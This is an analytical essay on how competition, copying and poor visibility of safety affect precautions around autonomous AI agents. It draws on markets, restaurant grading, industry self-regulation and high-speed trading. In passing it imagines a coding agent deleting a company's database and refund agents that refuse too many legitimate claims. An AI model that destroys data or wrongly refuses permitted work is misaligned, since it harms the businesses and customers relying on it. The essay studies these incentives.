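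Both sponsors also have a commercial interest in the findings. HP may benefit if managers believe that AI is spreading quickly. TeamViewer sells systems that act autonomously within limits, and its chief executive concludes from the survey that organisations will succeed by building such systems. These interests are a reason to treat the figures as weak evidence, though they don't make them false. Stated preferences may also differ from the permissions people actually choose. Vendors' surveys can also encourage imitation. Much like a retailer in the cascade, a manager who reads that half of all workers use agents learns how many have adopted them but not how well they worked.

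TeamViewer's IT leaders also expected nearly 40% of digital workplace services to run autonomously by 2030. If managers look ahead, as in the strategic account, such forecasts could make adoption more likely, but a manager could not learn from them what limits to set.

An organisation can copy others' decision to use an AI agent without copying how much they let it do alone, and most survey figures concern the decision to use one. An older study suggests why copying the limits may matter more among late adopters. *Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined more than 2,700 American hospitals that could adopt total quality management, a set of methods for steadily improving an organisation's work. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy from it. By analogy,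 the first retailers to use refund agents might set limits based on their own fraud records, while later ones accept whatever limits have become standard. The safety of the later agents would then depend largely on how careful those standard limits were.

### Copying caution

The cascade example also works in reverse. If the first two trials go badly, the third retailer keeps its clerk even if its own trial goes well, and so does every retailer after it. Retailers could then go on paying for checks that cost more than they save, and none would discover this by watching the others.

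A prominent failure can also reverse a cascade. Suppose 40 retailers have dropped their clerks when thieves steal millions from a well-known chain through its refund agent. If the others give the news the same weight as four bad trials, the public odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of dropping the clerk to 4 to 1 against. Even a retailer whose own trial went well would then do better to bring back its clerk. This caution might be as poorly founded as the earlier boldness, since the thieves may have used a flaw that only the chain's agent had. The three institutional routes could still reinforce it. Large customers could demand human approval in their contracts, uncertain retailers could copy the chain's new rules, and training courses could teach the theft as a warning.

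Rivalry doesn't always spread caution this way. In the earlier game, a retailer would follow a rival in tightening its limits under shared blame, but not if it always bore only 20% of the harm.

Whether copying loosens or tightens limits also depends on what firms can see of one another. Shops advertise instant refunds but seldom publish their fraud losses, so other retailers may never learn of small failures, while all of them hear at once about a theft that makes the news. Limits that firms copy from one another could therefore loosen gradually for months and then tighten within days.

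## When buyers can see how safe a product is

A retailer that can't see its rivals' fraud losses has a similar problem when it buys an agent. It can compare the prices of two refund agents and time a refund in a demonstration, but it can't easily tell which one will pay a thief. Observability of safety is how well a buyer can tell a careful product or firm from a careless one before harm occurs. It affects the direction of competition because sellers compete on what buyers can compare. A vendor that pays for extra checks has to charge more, and the checks can win it customers only if buyers can see that they make the product safer.

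### How hidden quality drives out careful sellers

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens when only the seller knows how good a product is. His main example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer even less.

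The same could happen to refund agents. In this invented example, the figures are per retailer per month. A careful agent costs its vendor $900 to supply and is worth $1,100 to the retailer. A careless agent costs $500 to supply and is worth only $600 to the retailer, who loses more to fraud. If half the agents on sale are careful and retailers can't tell which, they will pay at most $850, the average value of an agent. That doesn't cover the cost of supplying a careful agent, so careful vendors leave the market. Retailers then pay at most $600 for the careless agents that remain, though they would have paid $900 or more for an agent they knew was careful.

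Careful vendors can stay in business if they supply at least 60% of the agents, because the average agent is then worth $900 or more. But this assumes that vendors can't change the quality of their agents. A careful vendor that could would save $400 by becoming careless and still collect the average price.

### What repeat custom can do

Buyers also learn from experience, and the hope of repeat business can keep a seller honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that this requires the seller to earn more than its costs on good quality. A vendor that only breaks even on careful agents loses nothing when customers leave, so the risk of losing them gives it no reason not to cheat them.

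Let *p* be this premium, the monthly price minus the cost of supplying a careful agent. Let *s* be what the vendor saves each month by being careless, and *r* the monthly interest rate. If customers always discover carelessness within a month and then leave for good, staying careful pays when

*p*/*r* ≥ *s*.

The left side is the present value of all the premiums the vendor would lose, and the right side is what it gains by cheating for one month. If customers have only a chance *d* of discovering the carelessness each month, the condition becomes

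*dp*/*r* ≥ *s*, or *p* ≥ *rs*/*d*.

In the example, *s* is $400. With an interest rate of 1% a month, the vendor needs a premium of $4 if discovery is certain. It needs $40 if the chance of discovery is 10% a month, and $400 if the chance is 1%.

But there is a limit to the premium retailers will pay. If competition pushes the price of a careless agent down to its cost of $500, a retailer that buys one gains $100, so it will pay no more than $1,000 for a careful agent, which is a premium of $100. At that premium, reputation keeps the vendor careful only if customers have at least a 4% chance each month of discovering carelessness. A start-up that may not survive the year cares less about future income. If it discounts that income at 5% a month, the chance of discovery must be at least 20%.

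Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained why competition doesn't remove the premium. A new vendor has no record, so retailers at first pay it only what they would pay for a careless agent. It therefore loses $400 in its first month of supplying careful agents, and the later premium of $4 a month is a 1% return on that investment. A floor can also support reputation. If a rule forces the cheapest vendor to spend $700 on each agent, carelessness saves $200 instead of $400, and the premium needed to keep a vendor careful falls by half.

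### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a letter grade after each health inspection. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but diners could now see the result in the window. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their grades, while others left this optional for months.

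Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and tax records from 13,544 restaurants to study the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100 where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was optional, though some restaurants in the optional group may have been preparing for compulsory display.

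Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie looked at illness too. They found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, and officials around the world cited this result when they introduced their own grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the result but found another explanation. A large salmonella outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to one egg ranch, struck Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when Los Angeles introduced its grades. Reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties,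 none of which had changed its grading policy.

In a reply published the same year, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. The timing counts against this as a full explanation, because the salmonella rate in Los Angeles had already fallen by a fifth between 1994 and 1997. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, but they did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The grades therefore seem to have changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but nobody has shown that they reduced illness.

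In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave Los Angeles restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. A small vendor that builds its refund agent on a famous company's model could rely on that company's name in the same way. Even with these incentives, restaurant hygiene improved significantly once the cards went up, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

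### When a better score means a safer product

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-bypass patients for individual hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals and surgeons shifted operations toward healthier patients and outcomes worsened for sicker ones. They concluded that these report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

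A surgeon can lower their patients' death rate without getting better at surgery. If 80 of a surgeon's 100 patients each have a 1% risk of dying and the other 20 each have a 10% risk, the expected death rate is 2.8%. It falls to 1% if the surgeon turns the 20 away. The two states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can notice risks that the adjustment misses. Similarly, if buyers ranked refund agents by error rate, a vendor could have its agent pass every awkward claim to the retailer's clerk. The agent's error rate would fall, but the clerk's workload would grow.

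Car makers have less room for this in crash tests, because the tester chooses the crash. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared the ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, with deaths on the road. When a car was struck on the driver's side, the driver was 70% less likely to die in a car rated good than in one rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The study shows that the ratings track real danger, but not that publishing them led companies to build safer cars. Teoh and Lund worked for the institute, which issues the ratings. The ratings also cover only people inside the car, so a buyer can't use them to judge the danger to pedestrians.

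Restaurant grades are easier to game. Under the Los Angeles rules, a restaurant lost 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with 88 points and both faults could reach the 90 needed for an A by cleaning the toilet alone. Inspectors can also be lenient or inconsistent. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York.

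A published score is therefore most likely to improve safety when it measures something close to the harm, and when an independent tester chooses the cases and treats every seller alike. Buyers also have to notice the score when they choose. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. Adding a prominent warning for the same restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

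### What agent developers disclose

Buyers of AI agents have no posted safety grade to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protections against harmful actions, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

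| What the index recorded | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Published scores on capability tests | 9 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. Staufer and colleagues used only public material and ran no tests themselves, so a developer with a blank entry may still have done testing. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments.

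A seller's silence is hard to interpret in other markets too. In theory, buyers should assume the worst of a seller that hides its grade, so every seller except the worst should reveal it. But *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to post their grades, found that some of the best didn't, apparently because they had no need to prove themselves. So a retailer can't be sure that a vendor is careless just because it publishes nothing.

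A second index covers the companies that build the underlying models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this, a buyer can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

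The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025. They also raised the bar for several indicators, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

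The largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking can shame companies into avoiding last place without making them compete for the top.

The three highest scorers in the model index sell mainly to businesses, which might be expected to demand more. In the agent index, however, agents for businesses had the largest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The indexes measure different things, which may explain the contrast. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms document safety mainly as data security and compliance with standards. A retailer can therefore learn that a vendor stores customer data properly without learning how often the vendor's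 agent pays the wrong person.

### Why a careless agent is hard to spot

Serious failures are rare, so a trial may reveal little. Suppose a careless agent makes one disastrous payment in every 10,000 claims. A retailer that tries it on 1,000 claims has a 90% chance of seeing no disastrous payments. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need about 30,000 claims, or 30 weeks of business at 1,000 claims a week.

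A vendor's own tests can mislead the vendor as well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in past records but didn't help with patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet.

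Buyers would correct such errors faster if they shared their experience after purchase. But a retailer that has lost money to thieves has little reason to publicize the loss, and a count of known incidents can rank products in the wrong order. Claude Code had the fullest safety documentation in the agent index, yet it is among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. A buyer who only counted incidents would prefer Moonshot AI's agent, which is not among those eight but has information in only one of the index's eight categories.

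Even when a failure becomes public, buyers may not know whom to blame. Suppose a refund agent pays a forged $400 claim. The model misread the receipt, the vendor had built no check for forgeries, and the retailer had let the agent pay up to $500 alone, so each company can blame the other two. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem at HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model's behaviour. Agents used by retailers' customers add to the confusion, because for 21 of the 30 products the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, warns that this makes it harder for retailers to detect fraud and work out who was responsible when something goes wrong.

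All these difficulties lower *d*, the chance that a careless vendor loses its customers. With the figures above, reputation no longer keeps vendors careful once *d* drops below 4% a month.

### Refunds, code and job applications

Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between transport and social media applies to individual failures as well as whole industries. A refund agent's double payments are as easy to trace as a car crash, but its wrongful refusals, like the effects of social media, are hard to trace. Vendors therefore have good reason to compete on preventing overpayments, but they could also win business with agents that refuse too many claims.

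When a coding agent deletes a company's database, people notice within minutes, and a log of the agent's commands can show what happened. If the agent writes code with a security flaw, years may pass before an attacker finds it. By then several people and programs may have edited the same file, and the company may have changed vendors. A vendor's reputation is likely to suffer far more for the deletion than for the flaw, even if the flaw costs more.

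A hiring screen sorts job applications before a person reads them, and its harm is the hardest of the three to see. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, and an applicant can't tell a fair rejection from an unfair one. If a screen wrongly rejected 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, an auditor who checked 1,000 qualified applicants of each sex would find about 200 wrongful rejections among the women and 100 among the men. But the auditor would need records that the employer and the vendor hold, and neither is likely to win customers by publishing them.

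## The record of industries that policed themselves

When buyers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they may judge a whole trade by its worst member. A few stories of agents paying thieves could make shoppers wary of every retailer that uses agents. Careful firms then have a reason to police the rest. In industry self-regulation, companies hold one another to rules that go beyond the law, usually through a trade association. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities both tried it after disasters, with very different results. Mortgage lenders before 2008 and driverless-car developers had no body as strong as the nuclear industry's, so their records show more of what competition does when firms don't police one another.

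### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that only people living near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own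 progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme with federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so one that required emergency action after a spill of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one that required it only after a spill of 5,000 pounds. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, with lower emissions scoring better.

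Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That test can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

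Companies that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were also more likely to be members when the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that such companies could use membership as insurance. After an accident, a company could cite the code as proof of care, as long as outsiders couldn't check how well it had followed the code.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme directed public scrutiny toward the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect.

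Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out another weakness in the comparison in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a later study. Companies that were already struggling to cut pollution may have joined for help, and they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. The two researchers also doubted the output figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

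Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution was to look for reasons a company might join the programme that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), applied the method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. That would cancel nearly four years of the average plant's progress.

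The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead lowered the estimate to 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours.

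In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member, and the requirement took effect in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

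The content of the audits may explain these results. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted in a draft of their study, an auditor certifies that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, not that it has reached any particular level of emissions. Government rules had also expanded to cover 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so members and non-members had come to face many of the same requirements.

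### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the accident hurt every utility with nuclear plans. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former utility executive, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. By the end of 1979 the utilities had set up INPO to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of the change in nuclear safety that followed, presents the scheme as a surprising success.

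The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. An inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant, where the team examines operations, maintenance and training rather than checking compliance with a list of rules.

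Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all the utilities and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. When the commission wrote its report, about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it to the others at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

According to Wallace, the grades also affect the price of a plant's insurance and how much it covers. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and pressure from the industry among the ways it holds members to account.

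INPO cannot legally close a plant, but it tells the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can, about serious problems. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown.

The NRC ordered Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, to shut down on March 31, 1987, according to Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). The following January, INPO (1988) wrote to a committee of the owner's board about serious performance problems at the plant and in the company's head office. The letter shows that INPO could take its concerns to a company's directors. But INPO sent it nine months after the shutdown order, so it offers little evidence of whether INPO could have forced changes without the regulator.

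Nuclear plants' performance improved over INPO's first 30 years. Wallace reports that in the 1980s a typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2011 it ran at 91% and had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. But every utility had joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for the chemical industry. Stricter regulation and better engineering could account for some of the gains.

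Safety also saved money in this industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. King and Lenox add that the utilities were few and that government regulation limited competition among them. A utility that spent heavily on inspections was therefore at less risk of losing business to a cheaper rival than a retailer that keeps its clerk is.

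New competitors have been slow to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. More may join later, since many of these companies still have designs only on paper and will need insurers, who consult INPO's standards. But the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, citing the industry's strong safety culture as one reason. If start-ups stay outside INPO while the NRC reduces its oversight, they could face fewer checks than established operators.

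### Mortgage lending

Competition from newcomers weakened standards in American mortgage lending before the crash of 2008. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, measured lenders' caution mainly by the share of mortgage applications they denied in each metropolitan area. Denial rates fell more where lending was growing faster. When large new lenders entered an area, the established ones began to deny fewer applicants. Standards fell further where lenders sold more of their loans to investors.

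These findings reflect both competitive pressure and an externality. A bank that refused a doubtful borrower risked losing the business to a newcomer willing to lend. If the bank made the loan and then sold it, the buyer bore the loss when the borrower stopped paying. In the earlier game between two retailers, the equivalent would be to raise the profit from customers who switch and lower the share of harm that a careless firm bears.

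The study is limited as evidence of a race to the bottom, because a lower denial rate can also mean that better borrowers are applying or that lenders have become better at judging them. New lenders may also have chosen to enter areas where standards were about to fall anyway. Still, established lenders loosened their standards on average when new rivals arrived, though they could have screened more carefully and advertised their soundness.

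Government oversight did little to stop banks from misjudging the resulting investments they held. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and other banks failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission cites the programme as an example of self-policing with too little government behind it.

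### Driverless cars

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case for a race to the top on four companies developing self-driving cars. They describe Waymo as cautious about where it deploys its cars, open about its record and the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and critics accuse it of using its customers to test unfinished software. By 2025 Waymo led the market, Cruise was closing, and Uber had sold its unit. They conclude that safety and commercial success went together and that the link is causal.

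The details of Cruise's failure support a causal link, but one that ran more through regulators than through customers. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Narayanan and Kapoor call the loss of its licence a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, though they also describe regulation's role as "small but helpful". The regulators' rules may have been light, but their power to take cars off the road seems to have mattered a lot.

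Uber's case is less clear. One of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that safety was a factor in the sale. Uber was also losing a lot of money, which could have forced a sale even without the accident. The car had a human safety driver, but she was looking at her phone shortly before the crash, so her presence gave little protection.

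Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of their other differences. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, which could afford years of cautious testing. Wealth might explain both Waymo's safety and its success, although Cruise also had a rich owner, General Motors. Hindsight may also have biased the ranking, because a company's culture looks worse after a fatal crash. Tesla's result was still open when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, so only three companies' fortunes fit the claim.

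Tesla's later decisions make it the most useful test of the essay's claim. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car as a monitor. In January 2026 it began running some of the cars without a monitor. If Tesla gains business this way despite a worse safety record than Waymo's, that would count against the claim.

But a company can remove monitors without being reckless. Waymo, which has the stronger reputation for safety, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, five years before Tesla began its own service with monitors. The relevant difference is how much evidence a company gathers before it removes the person. A retailer, for example, might dismiss its clerk after a year of audited refunds or after only one good week.

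### What separated erosion from improvement

Case histories can show how a mechanism works, such as how losing a permit takes a firm's cars off the road, but not how often it works. Writers choose industries that succeeded or failed memorably. The commission chose INPO as a model to copy and the electric utilities' voluntary coal ash plan as a warning. That plan came to attention after a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A voluntary plan in an industry where nothing went wrong would have attracted little notice.

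Suppose 50 trades have an outside inspector and 50 don't, and five in each group suffer a disaster. Inspection made no difference, but a historian who wrote only about five disasters in trades without inspectors and five successes in trades with them would conclude that it works. The chemical studies avoid this problem because they compare hundreds of ordinary firms, but they too cover only one trade.

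| Industry | Who bore the harm | What outsiders could see | Who could punish laxity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Neighbours, mostly; firms shared the cost of accidents | Emissions records, but not how well a firm followed the code | The association, which expelled nobody | No sign of less pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Nuclear power | Neighbours, but a bad accident hurt every utility | Inspectors and rival executives saw each plant's grade | Regulator, insurers and other utilities | Large gains, with no comparison group |
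| Mortgages | Borrowers and investors who bought the loans | Little about the quality of a loan once the lender had sold it | Regulators, who relied on large banks to assess themselves | Standards fell as new lenders entered |
| Driverless cars | Passengers and other road users | Crashes, which people could trace to a company | State regulators | Two of the less careful companies left |

The industries differed most clearly in whether someone outside the trade could stop a careless firm from operating. A regulator could stop nuclear utilities and driverless-car companies, while a chemical company risked only expulsion from an association that never expelled anyone. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) also found that effective programmes rely on pressure from regulators or campaigners and on impartial checks. The certification studies show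 that even an impartial outside check can change nothing if it covers a firm's procedures and not its results.

For self-policing to work, the harm also has to reach the firm. Chemical companies probably reduced accidents, which damaged their own plants, but not pollution, which mostly damaged other people's health. Mortgage lenders loosened their standards most where they could pass bad loans on to others. Competition from newcomers is a third difference, though the evidence comes mainly from mortgages.

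On most of these points, ordinary uses of AI agents look more like the chemical or mortgage industry than nuclear power. The harm from wrongful refusals falls on customers. Buyers learn more about compliance than about results from what business platforms publish about safety, much as they do from certificates in the chemical industry. New vendors and deployers can enter the market easily, and a shop doesn't need a regulator's license to let software pay refunds.

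Some deployers already answer to a powerful regulator for reasons unrelated to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that aviation authorities have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. An airline that lets an agent decide whether a plane is fit to fly could therefore lose its permission to operate. It would risk far less by letting an agent refuse refunds.

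## High-speed trading before and after Knight Capital

Stockbrokers also answer to a powerful regulator, and they let software act alone long before AI agents existed. Until the early 2000s, people passed most orders on American exchanges from hand to hand, and at each step someone could notice a wrong price or quantity. *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (Clark, 2010) reports that by 2009 a handful of high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, accounted for an estimated 70% of trading on American stock markets. Nobody could approve those orders one at a time. Trading had moved from manual approval to auto-approve, with automated review only where a firm or an exchange installed it. Because these firms competed directly with one another, trading is the closest precedent for AI agents.

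### What a few microseconds are worth

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the race for speed on how exchanges process orders. Most exchanges accept orders continuously and handle them one by one, so the trader whose order arrives first gets the trade.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares of an index fund at $100.01 each. The price of a related contract in Chicago jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.06. Until the market maker withdraws its old offer, anyone who accepts it makes 5 cents a share, or $50 in total. If five rivals rush to buy and all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses the race to cancel five times in six, for an average loss of about $42 per race. It recovers that loss by offering slightly worse prices to everyone else.

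Each firm can gain by becoming a little faster, but safety checks slow it down. If a firm's computer spends 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) checking that each order makes sense, the firm loses every race to trade that it would otherwise have won by less than 10 microseconds.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured how often such races happen. It used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show who lost. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds.

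The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The three most successful firms won about 55% of the races, or 18% each on average. At £2 a race, a firm with that share would make about £19,000 a day from these 100 stocks on one exchange. A 10-microsecond check would put much of that income at risk. These figures show how much firms could gain from speed, but they don't show which precautions firms gave up to get it.

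### Checks that firms skipped

In the United States, only brokers can send orders directly to a stock exchange, so a hedge fund has to trade through one. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code without any check beforehand, a practice the industry called naked access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about it until afterwards.

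The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in shares. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), some brokers still refused to offer it because of the danger. The agency warned that without a rule these brokers "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it too, but this was a forecast, not a count of brokers that had given in.

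*How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), by Carol Clark of the Chicago Fed, draws on more than 30 interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and technology vendors. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems "apply fewer pre-trade checks to some trading strategies than others". The firms said they did this to reduce delay. A few said they altered old code and had it trading within minutes.

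Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, even though these did not stop every bad order. One exchange said it could spot a runaway program that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a large position. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange in the study had had at least one program run out of control. One firm had two such incidents. After the first, it added checks and corrected the code, but the correction introduced the bug that caused the second.

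The interviews support the claim that competition can weaken precautions, because firms gave speed as their reason for using fewer checks. They don't show how much precautions weakened over time, because the researchers compared strategies at only one point. A firm might also have had good reason to think a strategy with fewer checks was less risky, although firms did not give that reason.

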